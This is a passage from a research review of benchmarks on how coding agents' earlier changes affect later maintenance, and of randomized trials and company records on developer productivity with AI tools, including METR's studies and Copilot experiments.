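0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each change right would get through 20 changes 82% of the time, compared with 36% for an agent with a 95% chance. A benchmark that resets the code after each change would put these agents 4 points apart, but after 20 successive changes they would be 46 points apart. This calculation assumes that changes are independent, which real changes aren't. An agent may later repair what it broke, or an unnoticed fault may make the next change more likely to fail.

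### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models on 280 chains of 20 requests, which they made from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

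On human-written code, the agents completed about 95% of single requests. When they worked through chains of 20 requests, an average of 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing, and 39% had no failed request or broken test at any point. The 39% is close to the 36% calculated above.

| Model | Single requests on human code | Chains that work at the end | Chains with no fault at any point |
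|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

A benchmark that resets the code measures something like the first column, where all ten models are within 3.3 points of one another. The order in that column is also only weakly related to the order on chains, with a rank correlation of about 0.2. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest score on single requests but comes third on chains, while Claude Opus 4.8 is sixth on single requests and last on chains. The small differences on single requests could be due to chance, but then single requests can't be used to rank the models at all.

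Faults also made later requests harder. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when nothing earlier was failing, 89.4% when the code it was building on had one failed request, and 69.1% when it had three or more. Hard requests tend to come together, which explains part of this decline. But when agents started from the developers' code instead of their own, they failed the requests that followed a failure 9 to 19 percentage points less often. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. Agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures.

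Many of the projects are small, and models wrote the requests from the developers' tests. The developers' own patches pass every hidden test, so the chains are at least possible to complete.

### The same task on two histories

A fall in success along a chain doesn't reveal why the later tasks failed. They may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may have got in the way. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which they published in October. It has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, each consisting of three real maintenance changes in their original order. An episode runs as follows:

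1. The agent makes the first change, starting from the developers' code.
2. It attempts the second change twice, once on code with the developers' version of the first change and once on code with its own version.
3. It attempts the third change twice in the same way, with either the developers' or its own versions of the first two changes underneath.

Within each pair, the instruction, model, harness and hidden tests are the same, so only the inherited code differs. Before running any agents, the researchers replayed the developers' patches in order and confirmed that all earlier tests kept passing, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

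The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when building on their own earlier changes (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-history runs did 1.8 points better, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the later loss. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third.

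When Pan and colleagues also required all earlier tests to pass, the loss rose to 14.0 points. They then split the pairs by whether the code left by the agent's own previous changes was already failing earlier tests.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | All tests pass, developers' history | All tests pass, agent's history | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
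| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the inherited code was sound, agents did about as well on their own history as on the developers'. Their success rate was 2.3 points higher on their own history. The difference was 2.7 points (interval from −0.5 to +6.1) after the researchers removed tasks that an earlier change had already solved or that they couldn't check. When weighted by the number of pairs, the cases with failing code account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks.

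The null result is less certain for the new task alone. The difference on sound code was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so the data are compatible with a loss of nearly four points.

Most of the failures the agents inherited probably came from unfinished work rather than damage to old features. On average, the agents solved the first task only 43% of the time, and every unsolved first task counts as an inherited failure for the second. In 28% of the cases with failing code, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task. In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. On the next task, it found its own faulty method in the code and copied it. The same agent solved that second task when it started from the developers' version.

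### Small repositories and small patches

The repositories in SWE-Maintain are far smaller than most legacy systems. The median repository has 1,744 lines of Python, which one person could read in a day. The benchmark excludes repositories with more than 150,000 lines and those without a working test suite or recent activity. The median reference patch changes 17 lines in one file, so little poor design can accumulate over two earlier patches. *FeatureArc* (2026), another October benchmark in which agents build on earlier stages, has a median of 426 changed source lines per stage, about 25 times as many.

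Neither model is among today's strongest, and the best combination solved 53% of the first tasks. A stronger agent would leave fewer failures behind, so it might lose less over three changes. The instructions were also short (a median of 24 words), and the researchers wrote 137 of the 300 by rewording brief commit titles. Vague instructions may therefore have caused some of the failures, although the loss was similar for tasks with fuller descriptions.

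### Agent code that passes its tests

An earlier experiment found a loss even when the agent's first code had passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) turned existing benchmark tasks into two-step tasks with a method called CodeThread. They removed the bodies of selected functions in a repository and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the original code passed and still had the bug, or still lacked the feature, that the benchmark task was about. The agent then attempted the benchmark task on both the human version and the agent version.

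The tasks come from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On the 406 tasks where all four models could be compared, the average success rate was 5.5 points lower when agents had written the functions. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks (187) with either version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each lost about 6 points and GLM 4.7 lost nearly 10. Patel and colleagues also split these tasks by benchmark and found the largest loss, 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Average losses were larger for refactoring (8.2 points) than for bug fixes (4.1).

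To find the cause, Patel and colleagues examined the cases where the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Changes in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors raised the odds that the human version was the one that worked by a factor of 1.8. The length and complexity of the agent's code, measured in four standard ways, didn't predict which version would fail. In a typical case, the human function stops with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function substitutes an empty value and continues. The tests don't cover that situation, so both versions pass.

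These differences explain only some of the failures. A model reviewed 262 of the failures, traced about a fifth directly to such a change in behaviour, and found no link for most of the others. Contamination could also have contributed, because the human versions come from public repositories. Patel and colleagues ran each version only once per task, but chance alone would not explain why the results favoured the human version in 64% of the 454 cases where they differed.

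### Regressions over many rounds

Other benchmarks follow an agent's code for longer but don't compare it with human code on the same tasks. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of history from 68 Python repositories, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. Agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests from the end. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second changes the code to meet them.

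Their main measure, EvoScore, gives partial credit. Let n(c) be the number of tests that version c passes, c₀ the starting version and c* the developers' final version. Progress is

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))

as long as c passes at least as many tests as c₀. If it passes fewer, the divisor is n(c₀) and the result is negative. With 100 passing tests at the start and 150 at the end, a version that passes 125 gets 0.5 and one that passes 90 gets −0.1. EvoScore is the average of a(c) over all rounds, and the researchers can give later rounds more weight to favour agents whose code keeps improving.

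EvoScore depends on the net number of passing tests, so an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five gets the same score as one that fixes five and breaks none. The share of runs in which nothing broke is therefore more useful here. Of the 20 models tested, most achieved this in fewer than a quarter of runs, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. If a run lasted all 20 rounds, a 25% chance of finishing it without a regression would mean about a 93% chance of avoiding one in each round.

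Neither agent could run tests, however, so the programming agent learned of any damage only through the next round's requirements. Most developers let their agents run tests, so these figures probably exaggerate how often agents break things in normal use. They may be closer to what happens in a legacy system without tests. The results also date from the spring, and newer models from the same company always had higher EvoScores than older ones.

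### Bloated code

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them in stages, with 196 stages in total. One program begins as a search tool for Python files, then must support other programming languages, and later must find patterns in the structure of the code. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python has to rebuild much of it. The agents never see the tests and aren't told in advance what later stages will require.

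None of the 15 models completed a whole program. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Excluding the tests carried over from earlier stages raises its score to 28.1%, so nearly half of the stages that passed all their new tests failed at least one older test.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the degree to which complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. Each function f has a mass of

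mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines and 13 paths to 240 lines and 92 paths over eight stages.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python repositories. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. The agents' code also deteriorated several times faster per stage than the human code did per commit, but that comparison is unfair because a stage adds a whole feature, while a commit may change one line. The difference in averages is stronger evidence, although new command-line programs are a different kind of software from established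 libraries.

This bloat did little measurable harm to later work. Erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next stage (−0.018) and only a weak positive correlation with the cost of that stage (0.167). When the researchers instructed three GPT models to avoid wasteful code, erosion fell by between a third and more than a half, but the share of stages passed also fell, by 2.4 points on average. This suggests that bloated code was not the main reason for the agents' failures.

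### Probes for poor structure

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect poor structure directly. They wrote 21 small C++ repositories, each designed to make a shortcut tempting. In one, the task is to add a new way to enter search filters to a program that already has code for reading and checking them. A good solution passes the new input to the existing code, while the shortcut is to write a second version of that code. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate program checks for signs of the shortcut.

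The researchers tested 23 combinations of model and interface, using models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. These combinations solved 36.2% of the cases on average, and the best two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents, solved 57.1%. The success rate was 53.5% on cases with a single change and 20.6% on cases with several changes in a row. The code passed the tests but failed the structural check in 13.3% of all attempts, or about a quarter of the attempts that passed the tests.

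The models could not run code here either, which helps explain why so many attempts failed the ordinary tests or didn't compile. The structural checks also reflect their designers' views of good code. In one case, most combinations failed the check because they wrote a separate addition function for each type of number instead of one general function. Many C++ programmers would advise the general version, but four one-line functions are a small burden. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the code that failed their checks was actually harder to extend.

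### Broken behaviour or code that is hard to change

Agents might do worse on their own code because some of it is already broken, or because it works but is hard to change. Pan and colleagues found that nearly all of the loss occurred where the code was already failing tests. Cuadron and Gupta ran a similar comparison over longer chains of requests. They had agents retry each request until its tests passed, then compared how often agents succeeded at the next request on this code and on human code. The success rate was 1 point lower on the agents' code, on average across eleven models. Only three models did clearly worse, by 3 to 4 points.

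CodeThread's average loss of 5.5 points is less at odds with this finding than it seems. The interval for new tasks in SWE-Maintain includes a loss of nearly four points. CodeThread also uses larger repositories, and its losses were greatest on SWE-bench Pro, where the second step involves nearly 11 functions on average, compared with fewer than two on SWE-bench Verified. A small flaw in the first step is more likely to matter when the second touches more code. CodeThread's models are also older than those tested by Cuadron and Gupta, who found a loss of only 0.6 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

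Patel and colleagues could link only one feature of agent code to later failures: functions that hide errors. This is also a form of changed behaviour, since such a function is arguably broken already, even though the tests don't reveal it. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in a program that reads schedules. The developers made the whole file compatible with Python 3, while the agent corrected only the lines its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. On the third, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because other code in the file relied on definitions that only the developers had added.

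Broken behaviour, including behaviour that tests miss, therefore accounts for most of the loss over the next few changes. There is weaker evidence that agents' working code is hard to extend. That evidence consists mainly of measurements of the code, and in SlopCodeBench the measurement that most clearly distinguished agents' code from human code didn't predict failure.

That conclusion applies only when other agents are the next maintainers, and only over at most 20 changes. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, but a person may find it much harder. A randomized experiment with human developers has examined that question. Records of real projects are needed to tell whether those projects are becoming more repetitive and complex. A system that has been modified 158 times has also had far more time for small problems to add up than any of these benchmarks allow.

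### Running the earlier tests

Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests from all earlier tasks after every change. The agents in their experiment couldn't do this because the tests were hidden. The results for sound code suggest that most of the loss would have disappeared if the agents had seen and repaired all the failures. This is an extrapolation, because the tasks that followed sound code were also easier, even on the developers' history.

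Agents also don't fix everything they know is broken. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair it. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs broke other tests, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed 30% of their failures after one such message and between 54% and 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three bare messages, so a full test suite is better than a user who can say only that something is wrong, though it still wouldn't remove the whole loss.

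A legacy system may have no earlier tests to run. Agents can write their own, but in Cuadron and Gupta's chains these tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake, probably because an agent that misunderstands a request will test for the wrong thing. Review by a second model is no substitute for tests, since the ten models judged finished code correctly only 53% of the time. Half of that code was wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

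Recording what the old system does, as in the migration benchmark, would catch damage to features the request didn't concern. It would miss new features that were wrong from the start, because the old system has no correct output to compare them with. Many of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain were of that kind. Rare outputs, such as a payroll system's year-end statements, are also easy to leave out of the recording.

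Someone who knows what the new feature should do has to try it before the next change builds on it, and preferably save that check as a test. They don't need to be certain something is wrong before reporting a problem. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed work fell by at most 2 percentage points.

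## Randomized studies of developers

Agents rarely work as independently in companies as they do on benchmarks. A developer usually decides what to ask for, checks the result and can finish the job by hand. Randomized trials measure how access to AI changes that developer's working time or output. Researchers randomly allow AI for some people or tasks and forbid it for others, so the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

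An agent's success rate alone doesn't determine how much time a developer saves. Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes c minutes, and the result is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the developer starts again by hand. The expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p)T

which is shorter than T only if p is greater than c/T. If c is 20 minutes and the task takes an hour by hand, the agent must succeed more than a third of the time. A developer who knows the code well enough to do the task in 30 minutes needs it to succeed more than two thirds of the time. The same agent can therefore speed up one person and slow down another. Real developers can also repair a partly correct answer or do other work while the agent runs, so the formula understates the benefit.

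### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI tools affected 16 developers working on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. On average, the projects were 10 years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs, features and other work, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could appear more productive by dividing the same work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working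 time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. METR corrected for this with the regression

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

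where Tᵢ is the actual time for task i, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the forecast time without AI, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is then exp(β) − 1.

Tasks in the trial took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that allows for differences between developers gave a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown.

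Nearly everyone had expected a large speedup. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts, who knew the study's design and the developers' experience with AI, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers still predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest savings. They misjudged the average effect, which is what developers are usually asked about in surveys.

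### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, unclear evidence for ten and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

One of the five is the developers' optimism, which explains why they kept using tools that slowed them down. The other four concern the code and what developers know about it:

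- **Familiarity.** AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do from memory. It helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer, who was new to a feature of the version-control program Git, estimated that AI had saved three hours.
- **Size and complexity.** Developers reported that the tools made stray edits in large files and introduced errors during large refactorings.
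- **Unwritten knowledge.** One developer complained that the model didn't know it had to keep a particular line for "this weird case of backwards compatibility". Another said the AI behaved like a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% often had to make major changes.

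The projects' strict quality standards probably increased the time developers lost to unreliable output. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI code, and those in a sample of screen recordings spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning it up. In the formula above, strict standards raise c and lower p.

The evidence that familiarity contributed to the slowdown is stronger than the evidence that repository size did. METR asked developers to rate their experience with each kind of task before random assignment, so it could compare the slowdown between high and low ratings, though only for the second half of the trial. For size, METR relied on developers' comments and on the contrast with other trials, which used smaller programs. It didn't compare large and small repositories within the trial.

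One participant was the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a partial web browser engine with about a million lines of code. The maintainer took on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. One of those nine, an investigation of slow tests, took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. When writing new tests, the agent ignored conventions that were visible in neighbouring files, a fault that also led to many rejections in METR's maintainer review. It also relied on outdated knowledge of web standards instead of following the current text. After the maintainer had refined the prompt extensively, the agent could produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. The maintainer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, but not faster.

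The most common objection to the trial was that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He suspected that the trial mainly showed how long it takes to learn to work with AI. At first, only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that developers in earlier trials had no more experience with their tools and had still become faster. Over 90% of METR's developers had also prompted language models before. The evidence from the experienced Cursor user weakened when a second participant reported over 100 hours of experience before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two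 people are too few to settle the question, and Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

METR also ruled out several simpler explanations. The slowdown was 24% among developers who used similar editors with and without AI, and 21% among those who completed every task they had committed to. In 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI, METR found only three cases of a developer using it anyway.

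### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The experiment covers 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the original trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer or less mature.

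| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the follow-up include zero, so chance could account for either speedup. METR (2026) thinks that the true speedup is probably larger, because the experiment lost the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. This happened in four steps:

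1. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. They were probably the ones who expected the most from it.
2. Those who took part chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
3. The coin flip divided only the submitted tasks between the two conditions. That made the comparison fair for those tasks but revealed nothing about the missing ones.
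4. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that turn out to be slow, the average time without AI looks too short.

Withholding tasks can have a large effect. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40.

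| Tasks submitted | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 | 730 | −27% |
| All but two of the four with large savings | 800 | 650 | −19% |
| Only the six with small savings | 600 | 570 | −5% |

Developers who refuse to join a study can skew its results in the same way. Suppose half of all developers would save 10% of their time and half would save 50%, for an average of 30%. If half of the second group refuses to join, the average among the remaining developers is about 23%. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the same kinds of people and tasks would still be missing.

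This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them. The original trial partly supports this, since developers had little or no slowdown on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. One participant in the follow-up said they avoided tasks that they estimated would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Even if that estimate is far too optimistic, removing such tasks could change the result considerably.

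Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. The time saved understates the benefit if they wrote more tests and documentation with AI, and overstates it if they accepted worse code.

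METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The +19% and −18% estimates are not directly comparable, because the first covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to look for signs of what might be missing. The speedup across the whole sample was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%.

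TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the data that had gained most. This raised the estimated overall speedup to about 20%. TFD acknowledges that the calculation isn't a correction, because no one has data on the missing tasks. TFD also tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that produced a large difference, and gave no margins of error. But the assumption may be too cautious, since AI could save more time on tasks that people refuse to do without it than on any task in the sample.

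METR has considered several other designs. If each participant used AI for every task or for none, nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might make people more willing to comply. Researchers could also give everyone the same task.

### METR's comparison of two models

In METR's latest experiment, a November 2026 pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours on a fixed task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (gives it further training). METR randomly assigned every participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

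Nobody had to work without AI, so this design avoids the main reason for refusing to take part, but it also can't show how much either model helps compared with having none. The earlier trials left open whether a better model makes a person faster, and on this task it clearly did. But the task was one script with a measurable goal, its running time. Nobody had to fit the change into a large system or satisfy its maintainers, so the work resembled a benchmark task more than maintenance.

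### A fresh program and work at three companies

Earlier trials reported large gains from much weaker tools. The best known is by Peng and colleagues (2023), who studied GitHub Copilot for GitHub, the company that sells it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment had 95 freelance programmers write a JavaScript HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Those with Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code, finished 55.8% faster on average.

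The task was almost ideal for a language model. The programmers had no existing code to understand. Becker and colleagues note that they could also see the tests they had to pass, and that models were probably trained on many similar servers. The experiment shows that AI can help a great deal with a small, familiar kind of program, but not whether it helps as much when a change has to fit into a million lines of other people's code.

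Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks were the same size in both groups, that is about 21% less time per task. *Engineering Signals* also cites estimates that Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. The effect seems to have differed considerably even between two large companies using the same tool.

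These experiments are larger than METR's and cover ordinary paid work, but they count output, such as pull requests, that developers can divide as they like. A developer who submits two small pull requests instead of one large one appears twice as productive. Counting pull requests also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used non-randomized data from 718 firms, found that agents increased that time.

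The less experienced developers at the three companies gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) says that senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable speedup. That would fit METR's findings on familiarity, but *Engineering Signals* mentions only that the less experienced gained more.

Results from other trials conflict on whether more or less experienced developers benefit more from AI. Borg and colleagues describe an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved small programming problems in Python. They finished 42.3% faster with Copilot, and those who knew Python least gained the most. At Google, 96 developers worked on a realistic task in C++ and were 21% faster with AI, with more senior developers gaining more than junior ones. The overall speedup was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for developers'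 skill and familiarity with the task.

### Extending code that others wrote with AI

All these trials stop when the developer finishes the task, so they don't measure any extra work the code creates for the next developer. Borg and colleagues tested for this in a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each solution to new participants, who had to extend it without AI.

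Participants in the second stage took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to understand. The lead author works at CodeScene, the company that developed the score. Scores seemed slightly better when the original developer was a habitual AI user, but this result was highly uncertain.

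The first stage also suggested a large speedup. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and the estimated gain for habitual users was 55.9%. The researchers treat these results as observational, which makes them weaker evidence than the results of the randomized second stage.

The findings are reassuring about one further change to a small application. The experiment found no statistically significant difference, but it could have missed a modest harm, and small harms could add up over many changes. It also took place in late 2024, before most developers used coding agents. Its participants worked with assistants and could shape the code as they went, so it didn't test whether people can easily extend the bloated code that unattended agents wrote in *SlopCodeBench*.

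### Familiarity, maturity and legacy systems

The largest speedup was on a new program, and the only slowdown was on mature projects that the developers knew well. This pattern is consistent with AI helping less on familiar, mature code, but the trials also differ in their tools, participants and measures of success.

| Trial | Code | Main AI tools | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | New program | Copilot | 55.8% faster |
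| ANZ Bank | Small separate problems | Copilot | 42.3% faster |
| Borg and colleagues, first stage | Java application supplied by the researchers | Assistants of late 2024 | 30.7% less time (median) |
| Google | One C++ task | Completion, smart paste and chat | 21% faster |
| Three companies | Employees' ordinary work | Copilot | 26% more tasks |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own mature projects | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |
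| METR, late 2025 | Developers' own projects, some new or small | Tools of late 2025, including agents | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

METR's developers in early 2025 had better models than the developers in the Copilot trials, so weaker tools can't explain the slowdown. Differences in the work or the people must have reduced the benefit, or the Copilot trials' measures must have exaggerated it. METR required each change to meet its project's usual standards, while Peng and colleagues required only a program that passed its tests.

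The comparison of tasks within METR's original trial is better evidence that familiarity matters than the comparison between trials, because the same developers used the same tools on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It is still limited because the developers rated their own experience. METR also didn't assign familiar or unfamiliar tasks at random, so the familiar ones may differ in other ways.

The follow-up gives less support to the idea that a project's maturity affects how much AI helps. Its new developers included some from smaller and younger projects, yet their estimated speedup was smaller than that of the returning developers. The two groups may have withheld different tasks, and their intervals overlap so widely that the difference could be due to chance. The returning developers' result also suggests that better tools may have made up, within a year, for any slowdown that maturity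 and familiarity caused in early 2025.

Familiarity and maturity are also separate features, but METR's original trial combined them. Its developers knew their old code very well, whereas the people who understood a legacy system have often left. Someone changing such a system may need days to find the right place in the code, so T in the formula is large, and an agent that finds it could save more time than any did in METR's trial. Becker and colleagues point out that the trial's results are compatible with large speedups in unfamiliar codebases. Borg and colleagues describe a survey of 669 users of IBM's coding assistant, which found that they used it mainly to understand code and only secondarily to write it.

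The developers in METR's study could also recognize a change that would break backwards compatibility. A newcomer to a legacy system might accept the same change, and if a trial measured only completion time, the hours saved would appear as a gain.

A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning developers to old systems that they know or don't know, with and without AI. It would also need to follow the changes for months after completion and count the repairs. None of these trials did that, and none used a system with few tests and little surviving documentation. METR's 2025 result and the gains from Copilot therefore can't be applied directly to legacy maintenance.

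## Records from companies and open-source projects

Records from companies and open-source projects cover far more work than the trials and can track code for months after it is merged. But nobody assigned AI use at random, so the people who used it and the tasks they used it for may already have differed from the rest.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

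To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate comes from the regression

log yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁·Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂·log(1 + Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + εᵢₜ

where yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests by developer i in month t, αᵢ stands for lasting differences between developers, and γₜ for anything that affected everyone that month. Adoptedᵢₜ is 1 if the developer used AI that month, Cᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation.

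Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. The estimated increase was 46% at the level of use developers had accumulated by April 2026. The rest of the doubling in output occurred among both users and non-users, and the data can't show how much of it was also due to AI. Even the 46% is uncertain, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

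Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The older code includes a Ruby core that the company began writing in 2012. Newer repositories also use newer technology, so age itself may not be the cause. But the result is consistent with METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects. The company also has unlimited AI budgets and staff who still maintain the old code, and many owners of legacy systems lack these advantages.

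### What a revert rate misses

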